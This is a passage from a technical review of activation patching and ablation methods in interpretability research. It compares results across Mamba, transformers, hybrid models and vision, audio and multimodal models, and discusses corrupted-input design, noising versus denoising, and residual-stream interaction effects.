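Endy and colleagues argued that a simpler knockout was good enough. They wrote the state update as a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, like an attention matrix, and set chosen entries to zero. This is especially natural in Mamba-2, whose state update is mathematically a form of attention without the usual normalisation. In Mamba-1, the entry they set to zero corresponds to the amount that Sharma and colleagues had subtracted in their first attempt.

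The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop all information from token k reaching token t, and found that Mamba could often still access information about k. Endy and colleagues measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, and in which layers. They usually blocked nine neighbouring layers and a whole group of tokens, such as the subject, which left fewer other routes for the information. Information from the subject's last token could still leak into the words just after it. A fall in probability therefore shows that the answer depended on the blocked entries, but the absence of a fall wouldn't show that the information failed to arrive.

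The tests used 672 facts that all the models answered correctly. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a larger model of the Mamba-1 type) and GPT-2, blocking the route from the subject to the last token did clear damage in layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2 also depended on the relation words in its very early layers and on the first token of the prompt, while the Mamba models depended on the relation words only in later layers and hardly at all on the first token. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformer families, showed patterns similar to GPT-2's.

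When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from passing information to itself through the state in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result is hard to interpret as the removal of a contribution, and they had no explanation for it. They acknowledged that the knockout is not "ecological", and setting entries to zero can put a network into a condition that ordinary text never produces.

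Endy and colleagues also used a division that Mamba has and transformers lack. Each channel of Mamba's state fades at its own rate, so they could block the slowest-fading third and the fastest-fading third separately. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking every channel, and blocking the fastest third had little effect. A new architecture can therefore have its own parts that researchers can test separately, although Endy and colleagues described this result as correlational.

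### A step hidden inside the layer

A patch can run without error and still miss a step that happens between the points a researcher patches. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks of seven designs on the same memory task. Given a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then the query "C", the network had to answer "3". In each test they replaced the relevant key, here the first "C", with another symbol, then restored the original activation at one token in the input to the second layer.

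The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the largest version of four of the designs. Based and DeltaNet are other alternatives to the standard transformer.

| Design | No change | Key replaced | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
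| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In networks with attention, the first layer attaches each key to its value and the second looks up the pair, a two-step method called induction. In Mamba, the information was already at the query before the second layer began, so the model seemed to skip the first step and retrieve the answer directly.

Patching inside the layer changed that conclusion. Arora and colleagues restored the output of the first layer's convolution at different tokens. In nine of the ten trained networks that had learned the task, information about the key had moved to the next key in the list, here "F". The convolution therefore joined the key and value at "F", and the state update retrieved them later. Both steps of induction happened in a single layer, which is why patching between layers had missed them. Mamba couldn't learn this task when trained without a convolution.

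Access mattered here too, because Arora and colleagues had to load the trained weights into a slower version of Mamba, written in ordinary PyTorch, to reach the inside of the block. But they chose to look there because Based, which also succeeded at the task, had a convolution too, and better access alone would not have given them that reason.

### Newer Mamba models and hybrids

The units that researchers ablate can also differ between versions of one architecture, such as channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang's probe picked out the responsible units in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2. They suspect this is because the channels in each Mamba-2 head share a gate signal, which may leave no unit reserved for a single kind of token. To test whether grouping alone could explain the difference, they sorted Mamba-1's channels into random groups. The share of groups that responded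 only to the start of the text stayed at about 29 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of heads in Mamba-2. This result is consistent with the shared gate playing a role, but the two models also differ in component sizes and possibly in training data.

They also found that one name can refer to different interventions. In their Mamba-1 experiments, setting the gate signal to zero removes it entirely, but in Mamba-2 it leaves a learned constant in place, so the intervention is weaker. Comparing the two effect sizes would therefore mix a difference between the models with a difference between the interventions.

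Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differed in a retrieval test, in which they had to recover a "needle", a fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. Ablating the units that the probe had selected reduced success from 30 trials out of 30 to none in both. As a check, Jiang and Zhang ablated an equal number of other units with strong gate signals. Mamba-2 still found the needle every time, but Mamba-1 never did. So the selected units had a special role in Mamba-2's retrieval, while in Mamba-1 other units were essential too.

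When an architecture has no suitable unit to ablate, researchers may have to construct one. Mamba has no attention heads, so *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* weighted the state at each token by its influence, using an implicit attention matrix like the one behind Endy and colleagues' knockout, and summed the results. It then ablated individual dimensions of this sum. Its conclusions therefore depend on how the sum was constructed, whereas ablating a transformer's heads requires no such construction.

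Hybrid models combine attention with a recurrent mechanism, so the two can be compared within a single network. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small hybrids in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Falcon-H1 runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side in each of its 36 blocks. Qwen3.5 interleaves 18 layers of linear attention, which is a recurrent mechanism despite its name, with 6 layers of ordinary attention. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

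| Model | Nothing removed | Recurrent part removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |

The recurrent part seems more important in both models, but the comparison is much cleaner in Falcon-H1, where Borobia and colleagues could switch off one path in every block and leave the other path and the MLP running. In Qwen3.5, they had to skip whole layers, which removed the MLPs too, and they skipped three times as many layers in one condition as in the other. Removing 18 layers at random raised average perplexity even further, to about 1.7 million. They therefore warned against comparing the sizes of the effects across the two models. Full access to both models did not solve this problem, because their designs divide the computation in different places.

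In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three other hybrids, two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba. None could find a needle, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, they also changed the attention weights on individual tokens. Hiding the needle's tokens while the model wrote its answer reduced accuracy from 50.3 to 3.7 per cent, and hiding everything except those tokens raised it to 85.7 per cent. This experiment was simple because the attention layers, unlike the recurrent layers, have a weight for each earlier token.

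Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but their ablations show only that attention is necessary for retrieval in these models. The recurrent layers might still prepare the inputs that attention uses. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, linear attention builds the query and ordinary attention looks up the answer. Removing attention stops retrieval whether or not the other layers take part, so that experiment alone cannot show whether they do.

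### Does the language task produce the shared pattern?

Sharma and colleagues suggested that factual recall looks similar in Mamba and transformers because both learn to predict text from left to right. The model can first recognise the whole name "Michael Jordan" at its last token, and doing so there is useful for predicting the text that follows. Any network trained on this task, whatever its architecture, might therefore learn to look up facts about the subject at that token. They expected future left-to-right models to do the same.

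If they are right, the similar patching results reflect a real feature of both models. Mamba would also be an easier test of portability than it seems, because researchers were using the method to find a pattern they already knew from transformers. Arora and colleagues' memory task was a harder test because the mechanism took a different form in Mamba, and patching the locations that revealed it in a transformer gave misleading results.

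The evidence for the suggestion is mixed. Endy and colleagues found that every model they tested relied on the route from the subject to the last token, as the suggestion predicts, but the models used the relation words and the first token differently. The task may therefore determine when a model has to recognise the subject, while the rest depends on the architecture. Mamba can also solve similar tasks in different ways. When Arora and colleagues gave it a version of the memory task in which keys and values could be several tokens apart, it learned the task even without its convolution, and then used the same two-layer induction as attention models.

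All these models process text from left to right, so comparing them cannot show whether that order is responsible. A better test would use a model that processes the text on both sides of a gap. Such a model can use the words after a name to help identify it, so if Sharma and colleagues are right, its recall of facts should depend less on the name's last token.

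## How should the corrupted input be chosen?

The corrupted input should differ from the clean one in the property under study and in as little else as possible. A patch can change the output only if the copied activation differs between the two runs, so patching can't show how the model uses what the inputs have in common. Each patching result is therefore about one particular contrast, whatever the architecture.

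### One sentence, three contrasts

A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to register several things, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the answer should be a place. Zeroing a component could disrupt any of these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a second prompt lets the researcher choose which of these to vary.

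| Contrast | What patching can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | Parts that identify the landmark or recall its location | Parts that register the language, or that a place is wanted |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Parts that represent the language | Parts that recall the location, if the model uses the same ones in both languages |
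| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same prompt with "country" in place of "city" | Parts that select which fact to recall | Parts that identify the Colosseum |

The choice of corrupted input can change which components patching finds. Zhang and Nanda studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the missing name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the experiment found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence.

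Patching can also have zero effect because of how the inputs were chosen. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) compared runs of models that take both audio and text. The runs shared the same recording and instructions, so patching the recording and instruction positions restored none of the answer supported by the audio. Patching the last position before the answer gave an average recovery of 0.81. The zeros served as a check on the method and do not mean the models ignored the recording.

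### What to put in place of an ablated activation

The usual replacement values for an ablation differ in how far they take the network from its normal operation.

| Replacement | Does the network produce it in normal use? |
|---|---|
| Zero | Often never |
| Mean over many inputs | Often not, because an average of real activations need not be a real activation |
| Value from a randomly chosen input (resample ablation) | Yes, but perhaps never together with the other activations in the run |
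| Value from a matched input | Yes, and it usually fits the other activations better |

If a unit's activation is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, its mean may be 0, a value it takes for neither.

Setting a component's output to zero is especially disruptive in a network with a residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike any they normally receive. Mean ablation preserves the component's average contribution. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

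Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input, and only this part of the damage measures the component's importance. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give the model contradictory information.

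To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant a* that does the least damage on average over the task. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better. A random replacement does the average of the damage its possible values would do, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best of those values. All these replacements delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

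Li and Janson compared the methods on the same kind of name task in GPT-2. For the median component, the middle column shows the damage from a* as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched inputs.

| Replacement | Damage from a* as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
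|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Randomly chosen input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant a* | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant, so most of that damage was spoofing. Real activations from random inputs also did more damage than the mean, because a value from the wrong prompt contains specific false information, while a mean is vaguer.

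The optimal constant may be a value that the network never produces. Matched inputs avoid this problem, but Li and Janson note that building them takes human ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for some tasks. A matched input also resembles the original, so its activations may still contain some information about the answer.

### From random noise to matched words

The best-known early patching study didn't need a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Researchers can do this for any fact without finding a comparable subject, such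 as another landmark.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one clean activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

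Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with a different corruption. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and replaced each subject with a similar one of the same length in tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely noticeable with matched subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched subjects.

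This doesn't show which corruption is right, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the matched swap gave the sharper peak. The name task provides better evidence against noise. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 58 per cent of their attention on the right name, "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attended to "John" in the same way. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26 per cent of their attention on "Mary" and 21 per cent on "John".

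Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of another group of heads, which guide the name movers. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this gave 1.04 after the swap but 0.49 after the noise. So the noise removed the information about which name was repeated, but also disturbed the mechanism they were trying to study. They call this evidence tentative, but recommend matched words wherever possible, and noise only when no similar word exists or the tokens do not line up.

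A matched swap can also hide components if the researcher measures only the probability of the right answer. After the swap in the name task, the original answer had a probability of 0.03. A head that works against that answer could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, and the experiment missed one of two such heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which can fall below zero. It is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one.

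The amount of noise is another arbitrary choice. Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise.

Some researchers still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Meng and colleagues' procedure to models that fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In all four models tested, the subject's last token mattered in the early and middle layers. This counts against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that left-to-right training explains the importance of that token. But noise can exaggerate effects at this position, so the finding would be stronger if it also held with matched subjects.

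### When noising and denoising disagree

The choice of which run to patch also affects the result. Let c be the clean input, k the corrupted one, and A(c) and A(k) the values of component A on each. Write m(x) for the score of the clean answer on input x, and m(x, A = a) for that score when the researcher sets A to a. Then:

denoising effect of A = m(k, A = A(c)) − m(k)

noising effect of A = m(c) − m(c, A = A(k))

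Denoising tests whether the clean value of a component A is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the behaviour in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They give the example of a component C that reads from A and B and produces the behaviour.

| How C works | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
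|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

In a hypothetical circuit, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present. If both words are replaced with random ones, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted.

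Backup components, such as those Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM, create the opposite problem by weakening the effect of noising. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the original component was still detectable but looked less important than it was.

Causal theory defines both effects but gives no general reason to prefer one over the other. The better choice depends on how the parts combine, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

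### Real values in unreal combinations

Replacement values taken from real inputs can still produce an unrealistic activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the network's normal activations have two numbers and fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination of its points.

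Copying a whole activation avoids the problem at that location, though the activation may still not fit the rest of the run. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on Llama-type language models. These methods change part of an activation or reconstruct it, and all three produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

Such departures are harmless if the later layers ignore them. They can also produce a false confirmation, as in another of their examples. A network's decision depends on the sign of

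y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input to the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision switches as it would if h₂ carried the information, even though h₁ and h₂ together never affect the decision on natural inputs.

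Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. They also construct a network in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a unit that no natural input activates. In an extended version, the same intervention looks harmless in one context but changes the answer in another.

The cancellation example is awkward for the causal-theory explanation because the patch meets Woodward's conditions. It sets h₂ without changing the other causes of y, and h₂ is a cause of y. The mistake is to infer that h₂ contributes to the network's ordinary decisions. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to know which combinations of activations occur in practice.

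Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural activations. They apply the penalty to distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in an activation hold a given variable and swaps only those. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the variables already have the intended values. They then train the method both to change the behaviour correctly and to keep the resulting activation close to that average.

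A small penalty made the patched activations in a language model with 7 billion weights more natural without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In a small artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone lowered the patched activations' distance from natural ones from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

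The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues say that hidden pathways may remain even after the distance is reduced. The penalty also requires examples with the right combination of values. The language-model dataset contained few of these, so the team had to generate more.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead requires a proposed circuit to keep working for every replacement value in a specified range, and checks this by mathematical proof. The result does not depend on one chosen value, but researchers still have to choose the range.

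### Images

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. A single object is spread over many patches, so images have no equivalent of swapping one word in a sentence. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, made corrupted images by cutting out the object and having another model fill the gap with plausible background. They used 128 images for each class, such as "zebra". With these images, they could keep fewer than 10 per cent of the connections between components in one vision transformer, and it still recognised the class almost perfectly.

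Both images have the same background, so comparing them does not identify components that respond only to the background. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, but it means the comparison cannot show when a model recognises zebras partly by the grassland around them.

Other tasks require other edits. For a model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) removed one of two objects from the picture. Copying one of the remaining object's middle-layer activations from the two-object run into the one-object run raised the count from 1 to 2. The remaining object was the same in both pictures, so its activation must have contained information about the rest of the scene.

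Models that take both images and text allow more kinds of contrast. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced noise with pairs of related pictures, such as a puppy and a goat. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) used an edited copy of the same image, following Zhang and Nanda's advice to avoid noise. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) kept the image and changed the prompt, to find what determines whether a model relies on the image or on what it learned in training. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) had to score the whole answer instead of its first token, because the answers were numbers several tokens long.

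In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that two contrasts could give opposite answers about whether the last token in the same model gets visual information directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens. In one experiment, they paired images that had different answers to the same question. They changed the shapes in drawn images, matched photographs of different objects, and flipped photographs to exchange left and right. They then copied the question's activations from one run into the other in every layer.

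In the other experiment, the receiving run had an image of random noise. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task | Paired images: answers that followed the copied question tokens | Noise image: correct answers after copying the question tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Spatial relations between drawn shapes | 98.0% | 100% |
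| Spatial relations in photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |

For recognition, the question tokens appear irrelevant when the corrupted input is a paired image, but sufficient on their own when it is a noise image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally reads objects directly from the image tokens and can fall back on the question tokens when the image is useless. Blocking the last token's attention to the image barely changed recognition accuracy, which is consistent with such a fallback.

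The paired experiment is closer to normal use, but it is still unusual because the image tokens carry information about one object and the question tokens about another. Strictly, it shows only which source has more influence on the output when the two conflict.

Noise is also still common in work on vision-language models. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added noise to every visual token, at a strength that reduced accuracy to chance. The study also needed separate patching code for each of four model families because they take in images differently.

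### Sound and many-step generation

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) corrupted the audio input by replacing the sound with silence. This removes the acoustic information but keeps the number of audio tokens the same, so every activation still has a counterpart. Chen, Huang and Lee regard silence as a neutral baseline that avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

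But silence removes everything. If the question is whether the speaker is male or female, a patch that restores the answer may restore information about the speaker's sex, or only the fact that someone is speaking. Recordings of a man and a woman reading the same sentence would give a narrower contrast.

For models that generate their output over many steps, researchers also have to choose when to patch. Diffusion image generators, for example, gradually turn random noise into a picture. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) patched attention between two prompts to change the words written in an image. Starting the patch after the first few steps, when the overall layout already existed, preserved the picture better and improved the new text. *ActErase* (2026) notes that replacing whole layers of activations can spoil unrelated parts of an image,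 so it changes only a selected region. Both methods are for editing images, but patching to explain a model would have the same side effects.

Sometimes the contrast doesn't need a second input. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) ran a language model repeatedly on the same prompt and patched activations between a correct run and an incorrect one. Since a new run might have been correct anyway, the study also measured how often unpatched runs were. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and took some replacement activations from a different pass over the same input.

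Prompts of different lengths cause a simpler problem, because their tokens do not line up. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) matched activations by their position in the model's response instead. Patching the selected tokens recovered 16.2 per cent of the difference in one model's output and 19.3 per cent in another's.

### Who supplies the contrast

Causal theory explains why an experiment needs a contrast and what makes one clean, but choosing the contrast requires knowledge of the data and the model. Woodward's conditions explain why silence is a poor corrupted input when testing for the speaker's sex. They don't supply a better recording, or establish that a picture's background can be filled in convincingly or that an image generator determines the layout first.

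Access to activations helps even less with this choice. Salazar and colleagues could overwrite the same activations in both of their experiments, yet they got opposite answers about recognition. New kinds of input did require new code, as the access explanation predicts, but that code works equally well whether the contrast is good or bad.

Some datasets already contain contrasting pairs. Reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the preferred answer as the clean input and the other as the corrupted one. The researcher doesn't have to construct these pairs, but they may not isolate a single difference, since two answers can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once.

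Researchers can also agree on which contrasting inputs to use. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes the contrasting input for every example so that results are comparable. This removes one source of disagreement between methods, but all of them then miss whatever the chosen inputs don't test.

Better tools don't remove the difficulty of designing experiments. Before building a patching tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (*PatchLens*, 2026) gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a ready-made notebook for the logit lens, which only reads activations. The students had little trouble posing questions and writing single prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would let them generalise.

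## Why do residual streams complicate the causal reading?

A residual stream carries information around every component a researcher patches. Later layers respond to the component's output together with whatever bypassed it, so the effect of a patch can depend on which run supplies the rest of the stream. Noising (copying corrupted activations into the clean run) and denoising (the reverse) can therefore give very different results for the same component. The stream also makes some patches easier because it is a sum.

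### The sum and the bypass

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can patch the link from one layer to a later one by subtracting the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input and adding a replacement, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did in Mamba. If the stream starts as h₀ and the first three layers add o₁, o₂ and o₃, layer 4 receives h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + o₃. Replacing o₁ only in layer 4's input means that layers 2 and 3 still receive the clean o₁. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, layer 4's input would have no separate o₁ term to subtract.

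The same sum also lets information bypass a layer. Layer 2 receives h₀ + o₁, and that vector also continues past layer 2 in the stream. If a researcher replaces o₂ with its corrupted value, layer 3 receives h₀ + o₁ from the clean run plus o₂ from the corrupted one.

Even without a residual stream, information can bypass a single neuron through its neighbours. In a plain feed-forward network, a researcher can remove this bypass by patching a whole layer, because all the information has to pass through it. In a residual network, the stream also carries information past the whole layer's output. To remove every bypass, the researcher has to patch the stream itself at every token, which measures only the total effect.

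### The recanting witness

Researchers in causal inference met a related problem before transformers existed. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose someone wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia then needs two values at once, the one it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the one it has without AZT for its effect on the antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

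They prove that no experiment on patients can recover an effect of this kind. The proof uses two models that give identical experimental results. Applied to pneumonia, the models could describe two populations, each with three equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pneumonia only without AZT | Never pneumonia |
| Second | Pneumonia only with AZT | Pneumonia only with AZT |
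| Third | Pneumonia only with AZT | Pneumonia with or without AZT |

In both populations, one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT, so the populations cannot be distinguished by a trial. But the effect in question depends on what would happen to the same patient with and without the drug, and that differs between the two populations.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a transformer has a recanting witness at every layer, meaning a variable that must take two different values at once to isolate the effect along one path. To isolate the effect through one attention head, we would have to give the head the residual stream from one input while later layers receive the same stream from the other input, through the connection that bypasses the head.

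The impossibility result does not carry over to networks, because a researcher can run a network on both inputs, store both versions of the stream and send each where it is needed. Write access thus solves a problem that the medical researcher cannot solve. But later layers still respond to a mixture of two runs, and their response to one part can depend on the other. Avin and colleagues note that linear models can be an exception to their result, and a mixture is also harmless in a network if the later layers respond linearly.

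### Deriving the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues' main result follows from comparing four runs. Let m be the component's output and b everything that bypasses it. Write 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one, and let Y(b, m) be the score of the right answer. Then Y(1, 1) is the clean run and Y(0, 0) the corrupted run. Denoising the component gives Y(0, 1), and noising it gives Y(1, 0). The two effects are:

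denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, which is how much the component's effect changes when the bypass becomes clean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because the bypass keeps its corrupted value throughout.

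Three small examples show how the interaction can be zero, positive or negative:

| Output | Y(0, 0) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 1) | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b + m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b + m + bm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| max(b, m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, the bypass amplifies the component. In the third row, the component and the bypass back each other up, so noising the component changes nothing even though the component can produce the full output alone.

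All three outputs depend only on the sum b + m. As the sum goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the second output goes 0, 1, 3, which curves upwards, and the third goes 0, 1, 1, which curves downwards. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the stream were a single number, their formula would be:

interaction = change in m × change in b × average curvature of the later layers

For example, if the output is (b + m)², its curvature is 2. Raising b and m from 0 to 1 gives an interaction of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If b rises only to 0.1 while m still rises to 1, the interaction is 1.21 − 0.01 − 1 + 0 = 0.2. In a real stream the changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix, but the interaction is still small when the two prompts barely differ, and zero when the later layers are linear over the range of the changes.

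### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" can mean either effect. In Pearl's definition, only the mediator changes and everything else stays at its baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who uses the term for the mediator's effect when everything else has already changed. With the corrupted input as their baseline, their natural indirect effect is the noising effect, and Pearl's would be the denoising effect. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change from resetting a mediator during a run on an input x, which could be either input. Readers therefore have to check which run a study started from.

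Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on the choice of baseline. If the clean input is the baseline, the noising effect becomes the pure one (with its sign reversed) and the denoising effect includes the interaction, which stays the same. In medicine, the absence of treatment is a natural baseline, but neither the Colosseum input nor the Eiffel Tower input is a more natural baseline than the other. It is therefore safer to conclude that noising and denoising differ by the interaction than that the interaction contaminates noising in particular.

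### The size of the interaction in language models

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether the interaction matters in practice by ranking attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. The table shows how closely the two rankings agree in GPT-2 small, where 1 means an identical order.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
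| Name identification | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Name identification | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Agreement is lower when the prompts differ more, as the formula predicts. It was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for name identification with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

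Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction in their analysis, and they found nearly equal noising and denoising effects for attention heads on one set of gender-bias prompts. Those prompts differed by a single pronoun, which would keep the interaction small. On another gender-bias task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an agreement of only 0.603, so the assumption doesn't hold for all such tasks.

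A name-identification task with unrelated names shows what the two rankings leave out. The clean prompt repeats one of two names, and the correct answer is the other name. The corrupted prompt has three different names. The effects below are averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts and measured in logit difference (the right name's raw score minus the wrong one's). L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

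| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the missing name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect that a name repeats | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Its contribution is much smaller when the rest of the network also runs on the clean prompt. L5H5 has a larger effect under noising. It has little effect under denoising, which copies its signal about a repeated name into a prompt where no name repeats, so the signal is of almost no use. A researcher who used only one of these methods would underrate one of the two heads.

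These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known mechanism, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

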